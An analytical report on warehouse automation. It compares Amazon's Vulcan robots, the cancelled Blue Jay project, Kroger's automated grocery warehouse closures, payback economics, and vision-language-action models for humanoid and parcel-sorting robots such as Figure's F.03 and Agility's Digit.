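The engineers compared the two methods on one robot, randomly assigning each arriving pod to one of them. The robot averaged 307.6 units an hour over 695 pods with the original method and 326 over 227 pods with the learned one. The engineers put the gain at about 7%, although these averages give 6%. Both speeds are well above what the robots achieved in normal operation, so the percentage is probably more reliable than the speeds. Engineers must also collect new data for the learned model whenever they change the robot's movements.

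### Which parts are learned

No language model runs the system. Machine learning does most of the seeing, while engineers wrote the movements by hand.

| Part of the task | How it works |
|---|---|
| Outlining bins, bands and items | Neural networks trained on computer-made and real images |
| Measuring depth behind the bands | A neural network trained on pairs of images |
| Estimating space in a bin | Geometry, plus force measurements from earlier stows |
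| Estimating the chance of success | Past success rates in the 100,000 attempts, decision trees in the separate test |
| Moving, sweeping and inserting | Programmed sequences, guided by force sensors |

The engineers also trained a network that estimates free space from a picture of the bin and a text description of its contents. It reduced the typical error from 4.0 to 2.5 centimetres, but they ran it only on stored data. *Stow* mentions language models only once, as a possible way to set grip force and safety margins from what is known about an item. For instance, a model could infer from product names that a box of tissues needs a gentler grip than a box of screws.

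Pressman (2025) reported in *Amazon's newest robot, made in Massachusetts, gains a sense of touch* that generative AI helps Vulcan pick up items and find its way around the bins. According to Amazon Science's more specific account of the stowing robot, a generative model drew elastic bands onto artificial pictures of bins. Engineers used those pictures to train the vision software before the robot reached the warehouse.

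### Results from 100,000 attempts

By the time of the paper, the system had completed more than 500,000 stows in a large warehouse. Human observers classified the outcome of each of the latest 100,000 attempts. In an unproductive attempt, the robot kept hold of the item and sent it back to the buffer.

| Method | Attempts | Successful | Unproductive | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into free space | 79,795 | 90.72% | 5.68% | 3.60% |
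| After sweeping items aside | 20,204 | 66.67% | 23.66% | 9.68% |
| All attempts | 100,000 | 85.86% | 9.31% | 4.83% |

Based on these results and the average times, a robot doing only easy insertions would stow about 290 items an hour, and one doing only sweeps about 156, not counting the time for exchanging pods. The difference gives a good idea of how much harder contact makes the job, and it means that fuller shelves slow the robot down considerably. Unproductive attempts made up 9% of all attempts but took about 15% of the robot's working time. The engineers want to reduce them to 3% of attempts.

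Most defects were dropped items, which occurred in 3.77% of all attempts. Items were damaged in 0.24%, and the remaining 0.82% involved defects such as an item sticking out of a bin or a band that hadn't closed. The bands were the leading cause of drops. They failed to open fully in 4.8% of stows, and a band that catches an item can fling it back out. The software continued anyway because 60% of these attempts still worked. Soft goods were also difficult because they bend without pushing back much on the sensors. One soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, sagged and slid to the floor, and the force readings barely showed the problem.

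Falls caused more than a quarter of the damage. Another 14% came from inserting books, whose pages can catch on the next item and fold backwards. The gripper crushed some light boxes because it squeezed everything with the same force, which should be easy to correct. Damage to books may be harder to prevent, since a very small overlap is enough to cause it.

Hudson and colleagues write that damage must be very rare for such a system to make commercial sense. At a damage rate of 0.24%, robots doing all of Amazon's 14 billion yearly stows would damage more than 30 million items a year. The engineers give no damage rate for human workers, so it isn't clear how much worse that would be than current practice.

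In March 2025 the robots averaged 224 units an hour, about 8% slower than people on the same floor, who averaged 243. Comparing them on the same floor matters because stowing speed depends on which items arrive and how full the pods are. People were very quick with small items, slower with large ones, and slower still when they had to crouch or fetch a step ladder. The engineers estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, human stowers would work 4.5% faster and wouldn't need the ladder.

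The design target was more ambitious. The robot was meant to stow 80% of the items in the warehouse at 300 an hour, more than 20 hours a day, every day. Barchart reported that Vulcan could handle 75% of the million kinds of item at a warehouse in Spokane, Washington. That figure is separate from the robotics team's goal of automating 75% of Amazon's operations. It also isn't the share of items stowed, since some products arrive by the pallet and others once a month.

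### Labour for 1,000 items

These results can be roughly converted into working time by assuming that robots reach the target of stowing 80% of items but still work at the speed measured in March 2025.

| Work | Calculation | Hours of labour |
|---|---|---|
| People stow all 1,000 items | 1,000 ÷ 243 | 4.1 |
| People stow the 200 that robots don't | 200 ÷ 243 | 0.8 |
| One person feeds three robots with the other 800 | 800 ÷ (3 × 224) | 1.2 |
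| Total with robots, before fixing defects | | 2.0 |
| People fix 45 defects at one minute each | 45 ÷ 60 | 0.75 |
| Total with robots | | 2.8 |

At a success rate of 85.86%, the robots need about 932 attempts to stow 800 items, and 4.83% of those attempts, or 45, are defects. The robots would halve the labour if there were no defects, but the defects reduce the saving to about a third.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each defect takes a minute to handle. Picking a dropped box off the floor, inspecting it and sending it round again could easily take longer, particularly if someone has to stop a robot to reach it. If each defect took just under three minutes, the robots would save no labour. This may be why the engineers wrote that further growth would require "a disproportionate focus on reducing defects".

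The calculation leaves out the mistakes people make when stowing by hand and the work of the technicians who maintain the robots. Including the mistakes would make the robots look better, while including the technicians would make them look worse. The calculation also assumes that the 200 remaining items take no longer than average to stow. They might well take longer if they are the awkward ones, though people could be spared the top shelves in return.

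The feeder's job also sets a limit. To supply three robots that each stow 224 items an hour, the feeder has to check and place an item every 5.4 seconds, or every 4 seconds if the robots reached 300 an hour. Faster robots might need more feeders, or another machine to take items out of the totes.

### The picking version

A picking robot has less choice than a stowing robot, which can skip a difficult bin and use another. The picking robot has to fetch a particular item for a customer, wherever it is in the pile. It also pulls the item out sideways, which can drag other items along with it. When a robot lifts something out of an open box, gravity holds the neighbouring items down.

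The robot that Park and colleagues describe uses a hook arm for the bands and a suction cup that extends up to 20 centimetres into the bin. It finds the item without a barcode, by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of everything in that bin. During the pull, software tracks all the items ten times a second. If a neighbouring item starts to come out, the arm pauses and puts both back. These corrections raised the success rate from 86% to 91%. A conveyor directly below the bin catches the item.

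Before any of this, a filter decides which requests go to the robot. Amazon's warehouses already have camera towers that photograph passing pods. The software uses those pictures to check whether it can identify the item, whether something blocks it, whether there is room to move it past the frame, and whether it has a surface that suits suction. The remaining requests go to people. The filter cut the share of requests the robot abandoned before touching the item from more than 60% to below 20%.

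The trial ran in a live warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025 and handled more than 12,000 requests. For the last three months there are detailed counts:

| Stage, January to March 2025 | Requests | Share of all assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the robot | 6,561 | 100% |
| Robot attempted to pull the item out | 5,157 | 78.6% |
| Robot delivered the right item | 4,690 | 71.5% |

Amazon's headline success rate of more than 90% covers only attempts (4,690 ÷ 5,157). The 71.5% figure is more relevant to labour because a person had to handle the remaining requests, but it excludes those the filter had already sent to people. The engineers designed the system for up to 80% of customer requests. If the filter passed that many and the robot still completed 71.5% of them, robots would do about 57% of the picking.

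Nearly two-thirds of the failed attempts were missed picks, often because only the narrow edge of an item faced outward and the suction cup couldn't grip it. In about a quarter, the robot pulled out more than one item. It rarely picked the wrong item, and one cause was that the same earbuds came in black and white. Damage was rarer still, at seven cases. When the robot abandons a pick, a mobile robot has to carry the whole pod to a person's station, and the engineers warn that these extra trips could add to congestion on the floor.

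The paper doesn't report how many items the robot can pick in an hour. In the trial, it ran for about six hours on weekdays, which would put the load at roughly 17 requests an hour, but this doesn't show its top speed. The engineers are testing a blade with suction along its side, which could reach between tightly packed items. They have also tried neural networks that turn camera images straight into movements, an approach closer to the general-purpose models that other companies are building for humanoid robots. In early tests, the networks did about as well as the hand-written movements, but their failures were harder to trace and correct.

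### Vulcan in 2026

Amazon Science reported a pilot with six Vulcan stowing robots in Spokane. Amazon planned to add 30 more there, then deploy a larger group in Germany, where stowing and picking robots would work together. A large fulfilment centre might have 250 stowing stations. If the 36 Spokane robots each stowed 224 items an hour for 20 hours a day, they would stow about 160,000 items a day, or 0.4% of what people at Amazon stow by hand.

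In May 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that a picking robot was on trial in Hamburg and that more would be installed in the United States and Germany in 2026, before a worldwide rollout. 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, relays an interview that Scott Dresser of Amazon Robotics gave to Ars Technica in October 2026. Dresser expected wider use of Vulcan in 2027, which suggests that the rollout is taking a while. He also said only a few thousand of Amazon's robots were arms that handle goods or parcels directly.

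That number should grow quickly, since Amazon expected to more than double its robot arms during 2026, according to 虎嗅网. The total includes arms that do easier work than Vulcan, such as Robin, which sorts sealed parcels. Even Robin failed in 6.3% of its grasps in a test Amazon published in 2023, after a learned model had cut the rate from 7.7%. The article's results for Vulcan's picking were still from early 2025, so the current rates may be better.

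Amazon has described the purpose of these robots in somewhat different ways. According to Barchart, Parness said Vulcan would create higher-skilled jobs running and maintaining the machines instead of replacing people. Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, told Fortune the company aimed to eliminate "every menial, mundane, and repetitive job out there" and would find its employees higher-level tasks. For now, Amazon plans to give Vulcan most of the work on the highest and lowest shelves and leave the middle shelves, the fullest bins and bottles of liquid to people.

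## Blue Jay and Kroger's grocery warehouses, two automation projects cut back

While Amazon was testing Vulcan, it was also developing a robot called Blue Jay, which it dropped within months of showing it to the public. Kroger, the largest supermarket chain in the United States, announced in November 2025 that it would close three of its eight automated grocery warehouses. Both companies' machines could do at least a good part of the intended work. Cost seems to have been a factor in both decisions, though for Blue Jay only unnamed insiders have said so.

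### What Amazon said about Blue Jay at the launch

On 22 October 2025, Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system of several ceiling-mounted robot arms intended for its same-day sites. An ordinary order passes through a fulfilment centre of a million square feet or more, a sorting centre and a delivery station (Phenomenal World, 2026). A same-day site does all three jobs in one smaller building close to customers, so floor space is scarce.

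According to Amazon's own announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), Blue Jay combined three robotic stations into one. Its arms could stow items, pick them and bring together the items of each order. This saves space and probably some handling, since no machine has to put an item down for the next one to collect. A likely drawback is that a fault may stop all three jobs, whereas with separate stations the other two can carry on when one breaks down.

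Amazon was already testing the system at a site in South Carolina, where Greenawalt said it could handle about 75% of the types of item the company stores. Like Amazon's figure for Sparrow, this is a share of product types, and Greenawalt gave no speed or defect rate. Amazon had taken the system from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three or more years for Robin, Cardinal and Sparrow. It attributed the faster development to AI and digital twins, simulations with realistic physics that let engineers try out dozens of prototypes. Amazon expected Blue Jay to become a "core technology" for its same-day sites.

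### Two accounts of why it stopped

Business Insider's *Amazon pulls the plug on 'Blue Jay' warehouse robot* (17 February 2026) reported that the project had shut down in January, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. They blamed the robot's high cost, the complexity of manufacturing it and the difficulty of putting it into use. Many of the project's employees had moved to other robot work.

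The same people said the building was part of the problem. Amazon had designed Blue Jay for a type of same-day warehouse known internally as the Local Vending Machine, in which nearly all the automation forms one large connected structure. Jacobs adds in *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut* that hanging the arms from the ceiling complicated installation, and that the fixed layout left little room to rearrange them.

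Amazon confirmed the stop but described it differently. On 25 February it added a note to its launch announcement, saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations and that the underlying technology would continue to support employees. Spokesperson Terrence Clark told Business Insider that the company was "always experimenting" and that Blue Jay was one of several bets on warehouse robots. heise's *Amazon takes packing robot Blue Jay out of service* reported that Amazon also told TechCrunch that Blue Jay had been a prototype and that the company was speeding up the use of its technology. TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project* noted that Amazon hadn't made the prototype status clear at the launch. Clark's statements don't mention cost or installation.

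Both accounts could be true, because companies often end experiments that prove too expensive. The insiders' version is more specific. It also fits what Amazon reportedly plans to build next, but the same people described those plans, which weakens that support. It's also unclear how well Blue Jay worked. Business Insider's phrase "implementation challenges" could mean trouble installing the robot or running it every day, and heise took it to mean the latter. The only public evidence that the robot could do its job is Amazon's 75% figure.

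If the insiders are right, the faster development didn't help with manufacturing and installation, the stages that caused the project to fail. Simulation can show whether an arm will reach a shelf, but workers still have to build the arm and hang it from the roof.

### Flex Cell and Orbital

Business Insider's sources named two successors. Flex Cell is a robot system that will reuse parts of Blue Jay's technology but stand mostly on the floor. Orbital is a new design for a whole same-day warehouse, made of modules that Amazon can assemble in different ways. It suits smaller buildings, should handle chilled food, and might fit into the back of a shop run by Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain. The sources didn't expect the first Orbital warehouse to open before 2027.

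Brittain Ladd, a supply-chain consultant and former Amazon executive, gave a less flattering account. In late January 2026, Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon pins grocery ambitions on Orbital platform* quoted a post in which he passed on claims from employees who were losing their jobs. They said Amazon had cancelled the Local Vending Machine and had spent $612 million over five years trying to build an automated system for groceries and other goods. One said, "We are burning a lot of capital and we aren't delivering." Amazon didn't respond to the publication's request for comment. The claims are second-hand, from people with reason to be bitter, and the $612 million may cover the cancelled system as well as Orbital.

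Some of Amazon's other plans suggest that Orbital isn't ready. Ladd expected the company to use equipment from AutoStore, a Norwegian maker of storage robots, until Orbital was ready. Amazon is also planning very large shops with robot warehouses attached, the first due in Orland Park, Illinois, in late 2027. These would also use AutoStore's robots, according to Drecksler in *Amazon’s Project Kobe combines Walmart-style supercenters with robot warehouses*.

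### How a grid warehouse works

AutoStore's system and the one in Kroger's warehouses use the same basic idea. Kroger's came from Ocado, a British online supermarket that also sells its technology to other grocers. Plastic bins of groceries stand in tall stacks with no aisles between them, and wheeled robots drive on a grid of rails across the top. To fetch a bin, a robot stops over the right stack, lowers a gripper, and pulls the top bin up into its body. It then carries the bin to an opening and lowers it to a station, where a person, or at some sites a robot arm, moves the item into the customer's bag.

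This stores far more in the same space than shelves with aisles, but a robot can reach only the top bin of each stack. If the olive oil is in the sixth bin down, robots have to move five others first. The software has robots do much of this digging before the order is due, and can split the work among several of them. Robots return used bins to the tops of stacks, so frequently ordered items such as milk and bananas tend to stay near the top, while a rarely ordered spice sinks.

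Software also decides how to pack each order. Kroger said in 2022 that fragile items went on top, bags had to weigh about the same, and each order used as few bags as possible. Refrigerated vans then took up to 20 orders each, and drivers travelled up to 90 miles to deliver them.

Nearly all of this equipment has to be in place before the first order. A supermarket that has employees fill online orders from its own aisles can start with a few people and add more as orders grow.

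### Kroger's retreat

Kroger and Ocado planned 20 warehouses when they became partners in 2018, and had built eight by late 2025, according to Newsday. The first opened in Monroe, Ohio, in April 2021. In September 2023 Kroger paused construction to see whether the existing sites would meet its targets, Grocery Dive reported. It also closed three of the smaller depots that worked with them. Kroger was still planning to expand the network less than a year before deciding to shrink it.

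On 18 November 2025 Kroger announced that it would close three of the warehouses in January 2026. CoStar's *Kroger to accelerate store openings as it moves fulfillment to retail locations* gave their sizes:

| Warehouse | Floor area (square feet) |
|---|---|
| Frederick, Maryland | 717,135 |
| Groveland, Florida | 375,000 |
| Pleasant Prairie, Wisconsin | 330,000 |

The five others, in Ohio, Texas, Georgia, Colorado and Michigan, would stay open while Kroger watched their performance.

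Kroger said its automated network hadn't met its financial expectations, and that it would take impairment and related charges of about $2.6 billion in the third quarter of its 2025 financial year (The Shelby Report, 2025). An impairment charge lowers the recorded value of assets when a company no longer expects to earn that value back, so much of the $2.6 billion was probably money Kroger had already spent or committed. The total also included a new expense, a single payment of $350 million to Ocado, reported in Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses*.

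Kroger expected the changes to improve its online operating profit by about $400 million in 2026. If that forecast held, the extra profit would cover the $350 million payment to Ocado in about ten and a half months. The forecast also includes gains from other changes to the online business, so the closures alone would take longer to pay for themselves. This calculation leaves out the earlier spending because Kroger couldn't recover it by keeping the warehouses open.

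Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive who advises retailers, told Grocery Dive that the main flaw was locating the warehouses outside cities, where too few people nearby ordered groceries and the drive to reach them was long. Kroger's figures for its vans show how this could use up the labour that robots save. A delivery area 90 miles away means a 180-mile round trip, or four hours of driving at an assumed 45 miles an hour. That is 12 minutes per order for a van carrying 20 orders, or 24 minutes if the van is half full. If the grid saves half an hour of picking per order compared with an employee walking round a shop, the driving would reduce that saving to 18 minutes with a full van and 6 with a half-full one, not counting the time the driver spends carrying bags to doors.

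Kroger had bet that customers would accept slower delivery for reasonable prices, as Ocado's do in Britain, but Americans were getting used to deliveries within half an hour from services such as Instacart and DoorDash. A warehouse 90 miles away can't deliver that fast, but Kroger's 2,700 or so supermarkets are already close to customers. Ronald Sargent, the chairman and interim chief executive, wanted to fill online orders from them because this needed little new investment.

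Kroger's online sales had grown by double-digit percentages for five quarters in a row and still lost money, according to Warehouse Automation's *Why Kroger Is Closing Three of Its Ocado Automated Fulfillment Centers?*, so the trouble wasn't a general lack of demand. Kroger said it would keep using automated warehouses where demand was denser. Other grocers are still buying Ocado's system. *Ocado and Lotte launch automated fulfilment centre in South Korea* (Peachey, 2026) reported the opening of the first such centre there, and ISN Magazine's *Ocado and nemlig* (2026) covered a new Danish partner. These deals are evidence that some retailers expect the grids to pay, as Kroger did in 2018.

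Moving orders back to supermarkets means that people do much of the picking again. Kroger plans to try cheaper automation inside busy shops, but for now employees with trolleys pick most of the online orders that shops handle.

### When a warehouse robot pays for itself

Companies often judge a machine by its payback period, the time it takes for the savings to cover the cost of installing it:

payback in years = installation cost ÷ (annual labour saved − annual running cost)

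The labour saved depends on how much work passes through the building:

annual labour saved = items per year × labour cost saved per item

Neither Amazon nor Kroger has published enough figures to fill in these formulas for Blue Jay or the grocery grids. The nearest public figures are for another Amazon project, Tetromino. *Amazon eyes 'fully automated' delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Business Insider had obtained an internal plan for automated delivery stations. According to EcomCrew's *Amazon Wants Robots to Replace Your Delivery Driver*, the plan put the cost of a first site in 2028 at $103 million and of five more in 2029 at about $85 million each. Each site was meant to process parcels at about 2.5 times the rate of a current station. Amazon said the figures and dates no longer matched its plans, so they indicate only the rough scale of such a project.

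The example below uses the $85 million and assumes that automation saves one minute of work per parcel, that an hour of work costs $30 including benefits, and that maintenance, power and technicians cost $5 million a year however busy the site is. Automation then saves 50 cents of labor per parcel. The example also assumes that a current station handles 40,000 parcels a day, so one working 2.5 times as fast could handle 100,000.

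| Parcels per day | Labour saved per year | Left after running cost | Payback | Gain or loss after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $18.3 million | $13.3 million | 6.4 years | −$19 million | +$48 million | +$114 million |
| 70,000 | $12.8 million | $7.8 million | 10.9 years | −$46 million | −$7 million | +$32 million |
| 40,000 | $7.3 million | $2.3 million | 37 years | −$74 million | −$62 million | −$51 million |

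The robots work as well at 40,000 parcels a day as at 100,000, but they take almost six times as long to pay for themselves because the savings shrink while the running cost stays the same. Below about 27,000 parcels a day, the savings wouldn't cover the running cost, and the company would do better to switch the machines off. Kroger may have faced something like this at the sites it closed, which Fenyo said "were just not processing enough orders" to pay for the technology.

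To fill such a station with 100,000 parcels, Amazon would have to send it the work of two and a half ordinary stations, and many drivers would start further from their customers. The table doesn't include the cost of those longer drives.

It also leaves out interest, which at 8% a year would lengthen the payback at full volume from 6.4 years to about 9.4. But the $85 million may include the building, which Amazon would need with or without robots. If so, the payback would be shorter. Defects would reduce the saving, as they do with the stowing robot.

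The columns for 5, 10 and 15 years show the effect of the building's life. Even the busiest site loses money if the company abandons its layout after five years. Ceiling-mounted arms that fit only one type of warehouse carry this risk, and according to Ladd, Amazon cancelled the type of warehouse Blue Jay was made for.

Modular equipment reduces the risk because a company can move it when a site closes. Suppose that $30 million of the $85 million went on machines that Amazon could use at another site at full value. Closing the busiest station after five years would then leave a gain of about $11 million instead of a loss of $19 million. This is a good argument for floor-standing robots like Flex Cell and for Orbital's modules, although used machines would rarely keep all their value.

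Small modular sites still need enough orders. Fenyo doubted that automated systems inside shops would be worth their cost except where many people live and order online. According to Drecksler, Amazon projected that fulfilling orders at its planned giant shops would cost about 12% more than through its existing same-day network.

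## Humanoids and other robots run by general-purpose AI models

Blue Jay's arms suited only one type of warehouse, and Kroger's grids could only store and fetch bins of groceries. A robot that could learn many tasks would be a safer purchase, because its owner could give it different work when a building closed. Engineers are trying to build such robots with the methods behind language models. The best-known examples are humanoids, which have two arms and a torso and move on legs or wheels. Similar software can also run an ordinary arm bolted to a table.

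### How engineers build a vision-language-action model

Engineers build a vision-language-action model from a language model already trained on text and captioned images from the web. An image encoder cuts each camera picture into small squares and turns each square into a row of numbers, the same format the language model uses for words. At this stage the model can identify which parcel in a photograph is torn, but it can't move anything.

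Next, the engineers give the model a way to output movement. One method is to divide the range of each joint into, say, 256 steps, so a joint that turns through 180 degrees moves about 0.7 degrees per step. The model then predicts a step number the way a chatbot predicts the next word. But an arm with seven joints that takes 50 commands a second needs 350 numbers a second, and a large model that produces them one at a time falls behind. Some teams therefore compress a stretch of movement into a few codes, with the kind of tool that *ActionCodec2* (2026) presents. Others attach a smaller network that starts with random numbers and adjusts all 350 together until they form a smooth motion. With either method, the robot carries out a short stretch of movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

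Then comes training on demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, many times over, while a computer records the camera pictures, the joint positions and the instruction, such as "put the bag on the belt". The model learns to reproduce the movement from the pictures and the instruction, and training adjusts it to reduce this error:

error = average of (predicted movement − recorded movement)²

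Engineers usually train a robot's general-purpose AI model first on a large mixture of tasks, then on a smaller set of recordings from the job the robot will do.

A model trained by copying people tends to recover poorly from mistakes, because skilled operators rarely make them and the recordings contain few examples of recovery. If the gripper lands a centimetre to one side, the model is in a situation that its training hardly covered, so its next movement is likely to be worse and the errors accumulate.

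Practice can correct this. Physical Intelligence (2025), in *a VLA That Learns From Experience*, described a method in which the company's robots attempted a task and people stepped in to correct them. A second network learned to estimate how well each attempt was going. In simplified form, the method scores an action by the progress it made beyond what the network expected:

advantage = expected time left before the action − time the action took − expected time left after it

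An action that takes 2 seconds and cuts the expected time left from 40 seconds to 35 scores +3. If it instead knocks the box over and raises the expected time left to 50 seconds, it scores −12. The model trains on actions labelled good or bad, and the engineers prompt it for good ones when the robot is working.

Robots trained this way folded laundry in homes, made espresso and assembled boxes. Of these tasks, assembling boxes is the closest to warehouse packing. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company ran these tests itself, and practice may help most on the hardest tasks.

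### What carries over from language models

General-purpose models learn from pictures on the web what cardboard boxes, padded envelopes and medicine bottles look like, so engineers don't have to teach each robot to recognize them. A worker can also give the robot instructions in ordinary words. Some teams put more effort into training on images before adapting a model to robots. For example, *GroundingPI* (2026) trained a model to locate objects and read text in images, then adapted it to robot arms and self-driving cars.

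Web data contains very little about touch. A photograph doesn't show how hard to grip a soft bag, when an item has begun to slip, or how long to wait before letting go. This information has to come from robots, but many vision-language-action models take in only camera images and joint positions. Vulcan's hand-coded movements depend on force sensors.

An experiment in *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the language part of a robot's model contributes. A robot had to pick soft parcels one at a time out of a tightly packed container and place them on a conveyor or in slots. Each parcel held a medicine bottle, which left little surface to grip. The researchers removed some of the model's 18 language layers, the successive stages of calculation taken from a language model, and compared success rates in two set-ups.

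| Language layers kept | Success, first set-up | Success, second set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 63.3% | 75.0% |
| 9 | 65.0% | 71.7% |
| 2 | 55.0% | 66.7% |

Each percentage comes from 60 grasps, so the difference between 63.3% and 65.0% is one parcel. Removing half the language layers made no clear difference. The layers mattered more when conditions changed, and the two-layer version fell to 40% when the researchers took the container away. So a much smaller language model might do nearly as well on a familiar, repetitive job, and a better one probably wouldn't fix the grasping.

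Other tests found large differences between tasks. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) compared several models on a cheap robot arm. They succeeded in 70% to 95% of attempts to move a pen from one place to another, but none succeeded in more than 10% of attempts to sort objects by colour. Any current vision model can name a colour, so the difficulty was probably in connecting that knowledge to a long sequence of accurate movements. One of the smaller models did slightly worse on average than ACT, a simpler network with no language model. The arm was imprecise, which would lower every model's scores.

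Some engineers avoid the problem by using the learned model only for planning. *HUGIN* (2026) describes a working parcel-sorting cell of about 70 square metres, with one arm and several cameras. A vision-language model uses the camera images to pick the fullest compartment, the parcel nearest its exit and the cage with the most room. Conventional control software, with fixed safety checks, then directs the arm to grasp and place the parcel. The new Proteus probably divides the work similarly when it takes spoken requests.

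### Figure's parcel marathon

In May 2026 Figure, which makes humanoid robots, livestreamed its F.03 robots sorting parcels. The robots, run by the company's Helix model, found each parcel's barcode, picked the parcel up and laid it barcode down on a conveyor belt, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. This was a demonstration at Figure's headquarters in San Jose, California, without a paying customer.

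Figure had planned for its robots to sort parcels for eight hours. The run had already lasted more than twice that long when Ticong (2026) described it in *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages*, and Figure kept extending it. The website Noqta reported that the robots had sorted about 249,560 parcels after 200 hours, with three robots taking turns while the others charged. That is 1,248 parcels an hour, or one every 2.9 seconds.

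During the run, Figure also held a ten-hour contest between its robots and an intern, Aimé Gérard. Gérard won by 12,924 parcels to 12,732, according to humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*. California law required Gérard to take breaks, which the robots didn't need. If his breaks totaled an hour, he sorted about 1,436 parcels an hour while working, 13% more than the robots' 1,273. Over a full day the robots would sort far more, since no person works 24 hours.

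Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, said the first day passed with "zero failures", according to humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. But the news site myainews noted that the robots sometimes spent extra time trying and failing to pick up a parcel. Both accounts can be true if Adcock meant that the robots never stopped working. Figure said nobody steered the robots remotely. The coverage doesn't give the number of parcels that landed the wrong way up, and a scanner under the belt would miss those parcels.

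Figure's task was also easier than most warehouse handling, because the parcels were sealed, the robots could take whichever one came next, and nothing had to fit into a crowded bin. Sorting still employs many people, though, and similar machines are already in service in China. Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026) reported that China Post had deployed robots at its mail centre in Guangzhou to load parcels and spot irregular ones. If 1,200 an hour is the speed of one robot, it could handle 28,800 parcels a day working nonstop, and the centre would need about 226 such robots for the roughly 6.5 million items it processes daily. Xinhua didn't give the number deployed or the failure rate.

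### Digit's paid work

Digit, made by Agility Robotics of Oregon, has been doing paid warehouse work since 2024. It walks on birdlike legs and has claw-like hands (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, piloted Digit in late 2023. In June 2024, GXO and Agility signed a multi-year contract, which Agility Robotics (2024) called the first formal commercial deployment of humanoids.

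The Digit robots work at a site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, that handles goods for the clothing brand Spanx. They move totes from mobile robots to conveyors and stack totes on the floor. Amazon's STARK arm does much the same work, but Digit can walk to the next job. Agility's software coordinates the handover between the machines, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

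Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) announced the total on 20 November 2025, 73 weeks after the contract. That averages about 274 totes a day for the whole site, assuming a five-day week. A person moving one tote every 15 seconds would match that in just over an hour. The average is a poor guide to Digit's speed, because the robots may have started well after the contract date and probably worked for only part of each day. It does indicate that they had replaced very little labour there by late 2025.

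Agility gave more detail when it went public in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an article on an investment blog, reported that Agility listed three robots at GXO and gave an accuracy of about 98% "while on-task". Agility didn't publish totes per hour, the share of time the robots were available or how often they needed a person's help. "While on-task" may also exclude the hours when a robot stood idle or waited for someone to restart it. Agility counts more than 65,000 operating hours across all its customers, about what 31 full-time employees work in a year.

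Digit's record is only partial evidence of how well vision-language-action models work. Agility describes its software as a blend of traditional control methods, demonstrations by remote control, simulation and trial-and-error learning. Moving totes is also a narrow task that doesn't involve handling individual items.

GXO evidently finds the robots useful enough to order more, and plans to use Digit at two more sites, in North Carolina and Tennessee, from early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). But GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said that the company's humanoids hadn't yet earned a return and were a couple of years from doing so, Nexithon Technologies reported, citing Forbes. Amazon has invested in Agility and began testing Digit on empty totes in 2023, according to Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes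 first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*. Even so, Amazon chose Proteus and STARK to move carts and totes in its latest European plans.

| System | Task | Setting | Speed | Success rate | Human help | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure F.03 | Lay parcels barcode down on a belt | Demonstration, 200 hours | About 1,250 an hour | Unpublished | None, according to Figure | Figure |
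| China Post robots | Load and check parcels | In service | Up to 1,200 an hour | Unpublished | Unpublished | State media |
| Digit | Move totes to conveyors | Paid work since 2024 | Unpublished | About 98% "while on-task" | Unpublished | Agility |
| Model in *Drop-Then-Recovery* | Pick soft parcels from a full container | Test, 60 grasps per result | Not given | 63% to 75% | Not given | Its developers |

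### How many failures a warehouse can afford

The missing success rates matter because people have to deal with the failures. The number of failures depends on the robot's speed and its failure rate:

failures per hour = items per hour × failure rate

The time needed to fix them determines how many robots one person can look after:

robots per attendant = 60 ÷ (failures per hour × minutes per failure)

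The table applies both formulas to a robot that handles 300 items an hour, with one minute of human work per failure.

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Robots per attendant |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 15 | 4 |
| 98% | 6 | 10 |
| 99% | 3 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 200 |

At 75%, the robot creates more than an hour of work every hour, so the company would do better without it. Going from 95% to 99% lets one person look after five times as many robots. The real numbers in the last column would all be lower, because when two robots stop at once, one has to wait.

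The human time needed per item is the failure rate multiplied by the time a person spends on each failure, regardless of the robot's speed. At a 5% failure rate and one minute per failure, that is 3 seconds per item. A person working at 300 items an hour spends 12 seconds on each, so the robot saves 75% of the labour. At a 1% failure rate, it saves 95%.

Robots must be much more reliable to save labour on fast tasks than on slow ones. Gérard averaged 2.79 seconds per parcel, so if each failure takes a minute of human attention, a parcel robot saves labour only if it fails on fewer than 4.7% of parcels (2.79 ÷ 60). Halving the labour requires a failure rate of about 2.3%. Amazon's workers averaged 243 items an hour when stowing, or about 15 seconds per item, so the equivalent limit for stowing is almost 25%.

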